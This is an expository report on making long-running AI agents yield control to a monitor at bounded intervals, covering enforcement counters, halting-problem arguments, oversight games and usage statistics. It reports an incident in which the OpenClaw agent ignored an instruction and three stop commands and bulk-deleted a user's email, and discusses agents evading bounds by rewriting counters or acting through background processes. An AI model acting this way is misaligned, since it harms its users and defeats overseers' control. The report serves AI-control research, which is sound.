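# Bounded-interval yielding: making long-running AI agents hand control to a monitor on schedule

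## What yielding at bounded intervals means

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a software tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Bounded-interval yielding means building an agent so that it must stop and hand control to a monitor at least once in every interval of a fixed length. The monitor may be a person, an ordinary program or a second AI model. The agent does nothing further until the monitor lets it continue.

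The question matters more as agents work longer without supervision. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, by October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Those hours are how long a person would need, not how long the agents ran, but *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), a guide for software engineers, already covers agents whose tasks last days or weeks.

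"Bounded-interval yielding" is a description, since the idea has no settled name. Researchers on real-time computing have a theory of responses that must arrive by a deadline, AI safety researchers write about stopping an agent on demand, and others study when people should exercise control over an agent at all. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that several recent taxonomies of human oversight converge on control before and after the agent acts, with a person specifying the task and later inspecting the outcome. Sheridan's older theory of supervisory control would add monitoring and intervention while the agent acts. A yield bound divides that middle phase into short pieces and puts an inspection at the end of each.

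### The agent loop and the yield

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Control returns to the user only when the model returns a final message, which can be after hundreds of tool calls.

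Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the same cycle for its own agent software, using the example of an agent that repairs failing tests. On the first pass the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second it reads two files, on the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, and on the fourth it reports success. The tool results go back to the model after each pass "without yielding control back to your code". The software emits a stream of messages as it runs, so another program can watch the agent, but watching the agent does not pause it.

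Anthropic uses "turn" to mean one pass through the loop, while Bolin uses it to mean everything from the user's message to the final reply, so a limit of twenty turns would mean very different things in the two systems. In this report, a *step* is one pass, consisting of a model call and the tool calls it requests.

A *yield* is a point at which the agent stops running, the monitor can inspect its state, and the agent cannot act until the monitor returns control. The gap between two steps is a convenient place to yield. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole conversation (or a compacted version of it) with every request and does not rely on the server to remember the previous one. A pause between steps therefore doesn't interrupt any computation in the model. The harness can hold the next request for a second or a week and then send the same input, although the outside world may have changed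 in the meantime.

At a yield the monitor has four options:

- It can let the agent continue, in which case the harness sends the next request as it stands.
- It can redirect the agent by adding an instruction or changing its permissions. Codex already handles a change of permissions during a conversation by appending a message that describes the new ones.
- It can roll the agent back to an earlier point and discard the steps since then. Anthropic's software supplies one ingredient of this, because a developer can fork a saved session and try another approach while the original stays intact. A copy of the conversation does not bring back files that the agent has overwritten, so a full rollback needs saved copies of those too.
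- It can stop the run for good.

### The bound

Let r₀ be the moment the run starts, rₖ the moment at which control returns to the agent for the k-th time, and yₖ₊₁ the agent's next yield. The requirement is

yₖ₊₁ − rₖ ≤ D for every k, whatever the agent does.

D is the *yield bound*. The clock starts when control returns to the agent, so the time the monitor spends deliberating does not count toward D. With D set to 30 minutes, an agent that gets control at 10:00 must yield by 10:30. If the monitor then reads until 10:50, the next deadline is 11:20. Finishing the task within the interval also counts as yielding.

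The words "for every k" mean that each interval must be within the bound, not just the average. An agent that yields after five minutes nine times in a row and then runs for five hours before yielding again has an average interval of about 35 minutes, but it has broken a one-hour bound. "Whatever the agent does" is an even stronger requirement, because it covers behaviour that nobody has observed in testing. A thousand logged runs with every interval shorter than D are evidence that the agent usually yields on time, but they don't show that it must.

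Computer scientists sort such requirements into safety properties and liveness properties. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced both terms, which he took from the theory of Petri nets, a model of concurrent processes. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the now-standard definition of liveness and presented it alongside a formal definition of safety. They treat a program execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that ends repeats its last state forever) and a property P as a set of such sequences.

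P is a *safety property* if every violation appears in some finite part of the run and nothing later can repair it. In symbols, if an execution σ is not in P, then there is some i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any continuation β, where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. For example, mutual exclusion requires that two processes never be in a critical section of code at the same time, and if they ever are, the violation can be located in the log. P is a *liveness property* if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β that puts αβ in P. For example, guaranteed service requires that every request eventually gets an answer, and the answer may still come however long a request has waited.

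"The agent will eventually yield" is a liveness property, and it is of little use to a monitor because even after six days of silence, nobody could show that the agent had violated it. Even a promise to yield infinitely often allows the intervals to grow without limit, for example from one hour to two, then four, then eight.

With a fixed D, the violation becomes a particular state, in which the clock has passed rₖ + D and the agent is still running. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response required within a set time has many characteristics of safety, and he attributed this to the progress of time. The clock will pass rₖ + D whether or not the agent cooperates, so the agent can avoid this state only by yielding first. This is also why a mechanism outside the agent can enforce the bound.

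The bound does not ensure that the agent gets any work done, because a monitor that never returns control still satisfies it. A sensible specification would also include a separate liveness requirement that the agent eventually finishes its task.

### What the interval measures

D can be a number of seconds, but developers also limit agents by steps, tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or external actions, such as sending a message or changing a file. An interval that is short in one of these units can be very long in another.

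An agent that must yield after twenty steps does so after 100 seconds if each step lasts 5 seconds. If one of those steps contains a tool call that runs for 6 hours, the agent yields after more than 6 hours. If the tool call never returns, the agent never completes twenty steps, so it never yields and never violates its limit. Henzinger's point about time does not apply to steps because they do not advance by themselves as seconds do.

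A limit on steps also limits time only if each step has a maximum duration. If a model call can last at most M seconds and the tool calls in one step can together last at most T seconds, then N steps last at most N × (M + T) seconds. With N = 20, M = 60 and T = 600, that is 13,200 seconds, or 3 hours and 40 minutes. The limits must also hold whatever the agent does. The shell tool that Bolin describes takes a timeout for each command, but the model sets that timeout when it writes the tool call, so the timeout helps bound the interval only if the harness enforces its own maximum.

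Tokens measure how much the model has computed, so the count doesn't increase while a tool runs. The count can also arrive late. Anthropic's software lets a developer cap spending, which it calculates from token use, but it compares the total with the cap only after a response arrives. Spending can therefore exceed the cap by up to the cost of one response, plus whatever any subagents (helper agents started by the main agent) spend before they stop. A developer who needs a strict limit has to set the cap lower by that margin.

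Of these units, external actions are the closest to harm, but an agent can read and reason for hours without taking any. It is also not obvious what counts as one action, since a single shell command can start a script that sends ten thousand emails.

Clock time is the only one of these units that limits how long the monitor waits. But it is a poor measure of how much the agent has done, because in ten minutes an agent may only wait for a slow server, or it may edit two hundred files. A designer can set several limits and make the agent yield at whichever comes first. The time limit then ensures that the agent eventually yields, and a limit on actions keeps the work to review at each yield manageable.

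### Termination, interruption and approval

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limits on an agent's lifespan, so that an agent shuts down automatically if it has lost the orchestrator, the agent that started and directed it. Such a limit also bounds how long an agent runs unattended, but it differs from a yield because no one has to make a decision when the time is up, and the work does not continue. In practice, the distinction depends on what is preserved after the shutdown. When an agent built with Anthropic's software reaches its cap on steps, the run ends with an error, but the developer can resume the session with its full context. A developer who caps every run and inspects the result before resuming has in effect made the agent yield.

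With interruption on demand, the monitor chooses when to stop the agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask for standard mechanisms that let authorised overseers stop a single action or the whole run, a reliable record of the sub-processes the agent has delegated, and a safe way to resume if the stop proves unwarranted. Such an interruption happens only if a person or automated system notices a reason for it, whereas a scheduled yield happens even when nobody suspects anything. But if the agent goes wrong at 10:01 and its next yield is due at 10:30, a monitor who notices at once can do nothing for 29 minutes unless the system also supports interruption on demand.

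Approval of single actions resembles yielding more closely, because the agent waits while a reviewer decides, but when it pauses depends on which actions it chooses. Anthropic's software can hold a tool call for approval. If the reviewer refuses, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries something else. An agent that uses only tools the developer has approved in advance may never pause for review, however long it runs. The reviewer also sees only one action at a time, and a bad plan can consist of actions that each look harmless.

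### Four guarantees that are easy to confuse

A formal yield bound guarantees only that control passes on time. It doesn't guarantee that the agent's effects stop, that the monitor sees what happened, or that the monitor can still do something about it, though someone who hears that an agent "checks in every half hour" might assume any of these. An agent moving a company's customer records to a new database under a 30-minute bound meets this bound by yielding at minute 30, whether or not those other conditions hold.

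In minute 20, however, the agent started a copying script as a background process, and the script keeps running after the yield. Holding back the next model call doesn't affect a program that is already running, subagents working elsewhere or a payment order that has already reached a bank. Each has to be stopped separately. For instance, when spending reaches the cap in Anthropic's software, the software has to stop any background subagents as well as the main loop.

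The monitor may also not learn about the script. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the agent's software compacts the conversation, replacing older messages with a shorter substitute. According to Bolin, the substitute in Codex includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation in a form a reader cannot inspect. A monitor that looks only at the current conversation could find no trace of what the agent did in minute 20. Anthropic's software lets a developer archive the full transcript before compaction. This helps a lot, but a transcript of the agent's messages still omits whatever the script did after the agent launched it.

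Suppose the record is complete and shows that the agent deleted the only backup of the old database in minute 11. The agent yielded on time and the monitor can see what happened, but it cannot restore the backup. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. A shorter interval reduces the number of such actions that fit between two yields, but a deletion can take less than a second, so the interval would have to be impractically short to exclude even one. A check before the action could have prevented the deletion. One example is a *gate*, a component outside the agent that every external action must pass through and that can hold or refuse the action. A gate that held all deletions would have protected the backup regardless of when the agent yielded.

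## Why a bound can be enforced although halting cannot be decided

A yield bound must hold whatever the agent does, but enforcing it requires no prediction about the agent. It therefore survives the objection that there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop. Computer scientists have known this since the 1930s, and some researchers have concluded that nobody can reliably contain a sufficiently advanced AI.

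### Telling in advance whether an agent will yield

The *halting problem* is the task of working out, from a program's code and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for every program and input. Running the program and waiting does not solve it, because a program still running after nine days might stop on the tenth or never stop.

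Turing's argument also applies to whether an agent will yield. Suppose a program, WillYield, can read the code of any agent and always report correctly whether that agent will ever yield of its own accord. Someone can then write an agent that runs WillYield on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. If the prediction is "yes", the agent loops forever without yielding. If it is "no", the agent yields immediately. WillYield is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

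In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine whether a program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Examples include whether a program ever prints the letter X and whether an agent ever takes an action outside a permitted set. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as whether a program is longer than a hundred lines, which can still be checked.

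Both theorems rule out only a single method that gives the right answer for every program. It is still possible to get answers about individual programs. For example, a program that only prints one sentence will stop.

### The argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied these theorems to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They imagine containing it with two functions. Harm(R, D) determines whether running program R on input D, the state of the world, would harm people. Control(R, D) blocks the program if it would and lets it run otherwise.

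The proof that Harm cannot exist uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs any given program T on an input I in isolation, then harms people. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I. A function that could always tell whether HaltHarm is harmful could also tell whether any T halts, which Turing proved impossible.

The argument so far concerns arbitrary programs. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program, and that the state of the world may contain any program as input. They consider restricting the AI to programs that people can verify, but reject this because the problems they want a superintelligence to solve, such as epidemics and climate change, don't fit within the restrictions. They accept that approximate methods could still work, with an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

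In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected that nobody needs a method that works for arbitrary programs. Engineers study particular programs, which they can write to be easier to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER added that developers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. It also conceded that a program whose behaviour is predictable in principle may still be too complex to predict in practice.

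I think CSER is right about the logic, but its remedy fits today's programming agents badly.

An agent with a shell tool, like the one Bolin describes, can write and run any program. Forbidding this would take away the tool that makes the agent useful, but a developer who allows it cannot know in general whether a program the agent launches will ever finish.

The pessimistic argument also has newer forms. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) offers a proof that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. "Irreducible" means, roughly, that the only way to find out what the system does is to run it.

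All of this concerns prediction. Control, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, requires a single decision to approve or block a program before it starts, and that decision must cover everything the program will ever do. An enforcer of a yield bound makes no such decision. It only runs the agent, so it works even if the agent's behaviour is irreducible.

### Counting instead of predicting

No program can determine for every agent whether it will ever yield, but a computer can run any agent for N instructions and then suspend it. An instruction here is one elementary operation of the computer, which is much smaller than a step of the agent loop. The whole mechanism takes a few lines:

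```
count = 0
while the agent has not finished:
    if count == N:
        save the agent's state
        wait until the monitor returns control
        count = 0
    run one instruction of the agent
    count = count + 1
```

This loop does not examine the agent's code. It sets the count to 0 whenever control returns to the agent and adds one for every instruction. As long as the agent cannot alter the count or the loop, it either finishes or reaches N and waits. This proof covers every agent, including the one that defeated WillYield. That agent can still enter its endless loop, but it will stop when the count reaches N and wait until the monitor lets it continue.

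The run as a whole may still last forever, even though each segment between yields is finite. For example, an agent might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that there is no such number. The agent will finish only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who could tell whether it finishes could settle the conjecture. The counter can make the agent yield whether or not the conjecture is true. If the agent tests one number per count and N is 1,000, it yields after testing the even numbers from 4 to 2,002, again after those from 2,004 to 4,002, and so on.

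The argument holds only if each counted unit ends. A processor instruction normally does, but a step of the agent loop may contain a tool call that never returns, so practical designs add a timer that can interrupt a step.

### Termination and yielding

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, want designers to guarantee that every AI system reaches a final state and stays there, which is a stronger requirement than yielding.

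The argument begins with a single pass through an ordinary neural network, which always finishes because it consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. Designers can attach a judge, a function that checks each input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. When the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a default that the judge accepts, so it never releases an output that the judge would reject. Somebody still has to write a judge that captures what people want.

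Loops break this guarantee. A language model produces text one token at a time until it generates a special end marker, and nothing ensures that it will generate one. Deployed systems solve this by cutting the text off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent puts a second loop around the first, which removes the guarantee again, because a run that never ends may never produce a final output for the judge to inspect. Software can also prolong text generation on purpose. In one technique that Melo and colleagues describe, whenever a reasoning model would end its reasoning, the software suppresses the end marker and adds the word "Wait".

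To restore the guarantee, Melo and colleagues propose a global counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps, and no later input can bring it out of that state. They also suggest a utility function, U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), in which R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is much weaker than the counter because it works only if the agent maximises U, whereas a counter outside the model works whatever objective the model pursues. Melo and colleagues stress that a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its designers specified.

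A yield bound keeps the counter but drops the requirement that the system never leave its final state. At each yield the agent is as inactive as a halted program, and the judge has a finite segment to inspect, but the monitor can start the next segment. This suits an agent that has to look after a computer network for years and couldn't do its job if it halted permanently. Melo and colleagues compare their halting requirement to biological mortality, but a yield is closer to sleep, which they mention in passing as something humans also need.

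Requiring an agent to yield every N instructions is weaker than requiring it to terminate, because the agent can still do an unlimited amount over its lifetime. A monitor can cap the total by returning control at most K times, so the run lasts at most (K + 1) × N instructions. The judge also has less control than in the original scheme, where nothing leaves the system until the judge has approved it. A yielding agent acts on the world throughout a segment, so a judge that examines the segment at the yield can reject the agent's actions only after they have happened.

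Even full termination would not make a system safe, as Melo and colleagues say. It makes alignment decidable, meaning that a procedure could in principle check whether the system always satisfies the judge, and the answer may be no. The check may also be too slow to be practical, because a network that takes L bits of input has 2^L possible inputs to try. They suggest keeping such searches to around 2^80 possibilities, which would take a billion computers two weeks if each tried a billion inputs per second. But 80 bits hold only ten characters of plain text, and an agent's prompt can run to many thousands.

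### What an enforcer can achieve by watching

The counter belongs to a family of mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it if it is about to break a rule. Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties.

The proof relies on the enforcer having access only to the steps one run has taken so far, not to its future steps or to what the program would have done in other circumstances. The rule must therefore be one that each run satisfies or breaks regardless of other runs. The enforcer must stop a run that currently breaks the rule, even if later steps could correct the violation, because the program might end before taking them. Every forbidden run must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, or the enforcer would never act. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

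Schneider gives the example of a rule that no user is denied a resource forever, which is not a safety property unless it sets a fixed maximum wait. Similarly, an enforcer can enforce "the agent yields within D" but not "the agent eventually yields". It could guarantee that the agent eventually yields by imposing its own deadline, but it would then be enforcing the stricter rule.

Schneider's enforcers terminate the program, whereas a yield only suspends it. He notes that his result is materially the same if the enforcer instead replaces a forbidden step with an acceptable one, and a pause is such a replacement. He also shows that several enforcers running together enforce all their rules. A designer can therefore combine a time limit, a limit on actions and a gate without a new proof for the combination. Enforcing a stricter rule than necessary never breaks the original rule. For example,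 an enforcer that suspends the agent after 20 minutes also enforces a 30-minute bound, and one that never lets the agent start satisfies every safety property.

The converse is false. Some safety properties have no such enforcer, in some cases because an enforcer cannot control time. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating the actions an enforcer can prevent, such as the agent's next action, from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. If the deadline is 10:30 and the enforcer first reacts at 10:31, the agent has already irreversibly broken the bound. If suspending the agent can take up to five seconds, the enforcer has to begin by 10:29:55.

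This distinction also affects what a designer may count as a yield. "The agent sends the monitor an accurate summary within 30 minutes" is a safety property, since a missed deadline is a definite event. But an enforcer cannot write the summary, and stopping the agent would only ensure that the deadline is missed. The enforcer can guarantee "The agent is suspended within 30 minutes" because it can suspend the agent itself.

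### Checking a bounded segment before it runs

A bound on the length of a segment might also make prediction easier. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever misbehaving. The proof uses an agent that performs a forbidden action if and only if an arbitrary program halts, which is essentially the same construction as HaltHarm. But Nayebi argues that if the verifier looks only at the first H steps, a case he calls a "decidable island", a randomised test can check safety in a reasonable amount of time.

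The test simulates the agent in its environment for H steps, records whether it misbehaved, repeats this many times and averages the results. The agent counts as safe if the estimated rate of misbehaviour is below one quarter. This is much looser than the formal definition of safety in the same proposition, which requires the probability to be exactly zero. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of half-hour segments would usually pass. If the segments are independent, the probability that it misbehaves at least once in a day of 48 segments is more than 99%.

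A stricter threshold helps but requires more simulation. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 simulated segments without a failure, and no number of clean simulations shows that the rate is zero. The tester also needs a simulator that includes everything the agent may encounter, such as other people's websites and the people who answer its emails. The counter needs no simulator, and its guarantee has no error rate.

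A test of H steps gives no evidence about step H + 1, and an agent without a yield bound keeps running past step H. If the designer sets the yield bound to H steps or fewer, the agent stops within the tested range, and the monitor can test the next segment from the agent's current state before returning control.

### Agents that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broadest recent claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint that directly disputes Melo and colleagues. He grants that a verifier can check a safety property of one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though the search is intractable in the worst case. But Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every such property, whether it holds in all finite systems. He argues that limiting AI to finite machines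 that halt only moves the difficulty from the single system to the collection of all such systems.

This objection is only partly fair to Melo and colleagues, who propose assembling systems from components with proven properties and never claim to be able to check every finite machine. It is even weaker against the yield bound, because the proof about the counter holds for every agent and every N and didn't require a search through machines. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding statements of this kind, but particular ones can still be proved, as CSER said of Pythagoras's theorem.

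Gumbau Mezquita's result about self-modification matters more. He proves that, for a broad class of rewriting procedures and safety properties, no algorithm can always tell beforehand whether an agent that has passed a safety check will still have the property after it next rewrites its own code. He then distinguishes two ways of running such an agent. If the new version starts work while the verifier is still checking it, an unchecked system acts until the check finishes. If the agent halts after each modification and waits for the verdict, no unchecked version acts, but its work is delayed.

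The second way is to make the agent yield when it changes, rather than when the clock runs out. With a 30-minute bound, an agent that rewrites itself in minute 3 can run the new version for 27 minutes before anyone looks at it. To prevent this, the designer has to make every self-modification a yield point as well, or have a gate hold the new code until the monitor has examined it. The agent must also be unable to rewrite the counter, because an agent that can do so can remove the bound.

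Gumbau Mezquita is equally pessimistic about using one AI to supervise another. He argues that to verify everything a general agent might do, the supervisor would have to be a general agent too, and would then need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This problem applies to a monitor that has to judge whether the agent's work is safe. The counter avoids it because it only has to count to N, which requires no understanding of the agent. An engineer can check a program that simple without the help of a more powerful one.

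## Yielding by the agent's own decision

An agent usually stops because the model decides to, although a counter outside the model can make any agent yield on time. Yielding that depends on the model's decision is *cooperative*. It adds little overhead and lets the agent stop when it has a reason to, such as an ambiguous instruction. However, it cannot guarantee a yield bound, no matter how well the model behaves on average.

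### How an agent hands back control

In the loop Bolin describes, the model yields by sending a message without a tool call. The harness does not act on the message's text, so if the model writes that it will pause for approval but requests a tool call in the same response, the harness runs the tool and the loop continues.

Developers can train a model to stop more often by giving it tasks with missing or ambiguous details and rewarding it for asking instead of guessing. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

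A user can also tell the agent to check in, for example before it deletes anything or after every ten files. This requires no training, but it works only while the instruction is in the text that the model receives, and the model has to recognise when the instruction applies. An instruction such as "Report every 30 minutes" is harder to follow because a model has no clock, so the harness or a tool has to supply the time.

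A developer can also give the model a tool for yielding, which might be named "return to user". The model calls it with a question or a summary, and the harness suspends the loop until somebody answers. The developer can program the harness to save copies of the agent's files at that point, notify the monitor and refuse any other tool calls in the same response. Once the model has called the tool, ordinary code carries out the yield and the model can't reverse it, but the model may never call the tool.

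Windows 3.1 and Apple's Mac OS up to version 9 had the same weakness. They used *cooperative multitasking*, in which a program kept the processor until it called a system function that let other programs run. If a program entered an endless loop without making that call, all the others froze, and the user often had to restart the computer.

An agent is less predictable than those programs were. A programmer could read a word processor's code and check that its main loop always reached the call. A model contains no such line of code to check, because the agent decides at each step whether to yield, and that decision depends on everything in its context. The failure is also harder to notice than a frozen screen, because an agent that should have stopped an hour ago still appears to be working.

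### How long Claude works before it stops

Anthropic's study measured how cooperative yielding works in practice. It used interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on its models. A "turn" in this study runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. (This is closer to Bolin's use of the word than to the one in Anthropic's software documentation.)

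Most turns are short. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the same chart shows a rebound after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The data end in February 2026, so they may understate how long agents run now.

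The rise stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that better models don't fully explain it, and that existing models could work alone for longer than people let them. The short turns therefore reflect how people were using Claude at the time, and the same model could run for much longer if users gave it larger tasks.

Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the default settings require approval of every action, which pushes new users towards that style,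 and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic uses the finding to argue against rules that would make people approve every action, and thinks oversight should put people in a position to intervene when it matters.

Claude itself stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, these were the most common reasons for stopping:

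| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

All of these reasons come from the task, and none is how long Claude had been working, which is the only thing a yield bound depends on. Of the users' reasons for interrupting, 17% were that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In those cases the agent had not stopped itself when the user thought it should.

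The study covers one provider, and its Claude Code data come overwhelmingly from software engineering, where people can test an agent's work before they release it. Claude assigned the labels for task complexity and for the reasons in the table, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The turn lengths don't depend on Claude's labels, but an interruption ends a turn, so some recorded turns would have lasted longer if the user had not been watching.

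### A game between the agent and its overseer

Stopping often helps little if the agent stops at the wrong times. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study the conditions under which an agent that chooses when to defer will choose well. They start with an agent whose behaviour is already fixed, so that it would take action σ(s) in each state s, and add a small layer of decisions around it. In every state, the agent chooses to *play* (act on its own) or *ask* (defer). At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee* without seeing the agent's choice.

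| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | σ(s) goes ahead | σ(s) goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | σ(s) goes ahead | The human can replace σ(s) or shut the agent down |

The human can change what happens only if the agent asks, so monitoring the agent closely makes no difference when it acts without asking.

The main theorem has two conditions. The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. This means that there is a single function Φ of both players' policies such that, whenever one player changes its policy and the other does not, the value to that player changes by exactly as much as Φ does. (A policy is a rule for choosing in each state, and value is the total reward a player can expect, with later rewards counting for less.) It follows that

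V_agent = Φ + U_agent, where U_agent depends only on the human's policy, and

V_human = Φ + U_human, where U_human depends only on the agent's policy.

The other condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that U_human does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing in some state.

Suppose the agent makes this switch and is no worse off. The human's policy has not changed, so U_agent has not changed either, and Φ cannot have fallen. By assumption, U_human has not fallen. The human's value is the sum of Φ and U_human, so the human is no worse off. In such a game, the agent can never benefit from asking less often if doing so makes the human worse off.

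The ask-burden assumption fails if people benefit from being asked even when they change nothing. An engineer may review an agent's work to stay familiar with a system she might have to take over, and a bank may need a record that a person looked at each batch of payments. Both lose that benefit whenever the agent plays instead of asking. Scheduled yields serve some of the same purposes.

The potential-game condition is also demanding. The simplest way to satisfy it is to give both players the same reward, as Overman and Bayati do in their experiment. The theorem then adds very little, since anything that raises the agent's value raises the human's by definition. The hard part is getting a real agent to pursue that reward. If each player's reward may differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the human's loss from a switch can be as large as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied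 to each later step. With Overman and Bayati's γ of 0.99, that is 400κ.

The shared reward in the experiment deducts 50 for an unsafe action, 0.1 each time the agent asks, 0.05 each time the human oversees, and a small amount for each step. A private difference of 0.125 per step would therefore allow a loss of 50, the same as one unsafe action.

Overman and Bayati prove that the best joint policy under this kind of reward never takes an unsafe action and uses no more oversight than safety requires. But their learning method is only guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. One such equilibrium is for the agent always to play and the human always to trust, which lets every unsafe action in σ go ahead. Neither player gains by changing alone. If the agent starts asking, the human still trusts, so the same action goes ahead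 and both players lose 0.1, and if the human starts overseeing, the agent still plays and both lose 0.05.

This outcome did not occur in the experiment. After the agent had learned to cross a 15-by-15 grid of four rooms, the experimenters declared a random quarter of the open squares forbidden. The simulated human knew which moves were safe but not which ones led to the goal, so overseeing replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. At first the agent often entered forbidden squares, but the violations dropped to zero during training. After about 3,500 of the 10,000 training rounds, the agent and the human began to skip asking and overseeing in safe areas but continued both near forbidden squares. The agent still reached the goal, but by a less efficient route.

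Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the players need a safe place to make their early mistakes, and warn that the agent may learn not to ask if the human can prevent harm only by halting the work. Even the best policy does not guarantee a monitor regular yields. Each question carries a penalty, so an agent that stays among safe squares for a million steps should never ask.

### An instruction that disappeared

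A well-publicised case from February 2026 involved Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their e-mail and other services. Yue asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2026)), this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost.

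The agent began moving e-mail to the trash in bulk. One comment in its commands was about continuing to loop until everything old was gone. From 6:00 to 6:03 pm Yue sent it four messages, one asking what it was doing and three telling it to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer that hosted it and kill the processes. Fortune (2026) and other outlets retold the story from her posts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says this "reportedly" happened, which is fair, since the evidence is Yue's own account and screenshots.

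Compaction may not have been the cause. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the agent's reply when Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If that reply was accurate, the agent still had the instruction in its context and ignored it. But Yue's question had just restated the instruction, so the model could have given this answer even if the instruction was missing from its context during the deletions.

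Under either explanation, the agent failed to yield at the one point where its user had told it to. The weeks of success on the test inbox were no protection, because that inbox was too small to cause compaction. OpenAI has also found that models forget instructions on long runs. Yue was supervising the way Anthropic says experienced users do, by watching and stepping in, but she could not stop the agent from her phone.

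The agent afterwards wrote the rule into a memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that this file's contents survive compaction, unlike an instruction in the chat. The rule is therefore less likely to disappear, but the model still has to follow it. According to the article, readers also told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they were right, her longer messages may have reached the model only as ordinary text, leaving the model to decide whether to stop. Researchers have separately tested whether models obey stop signals.

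### Repeating the instructions

A developer can try to keep an instruction effective by repeating it. In *LLM Reinforcement in Context*, Rivasseau (2025) proposes inserting short reminders into the model's context at regular intervals. He calls them "interruptions", although they do not hand control to anyone.

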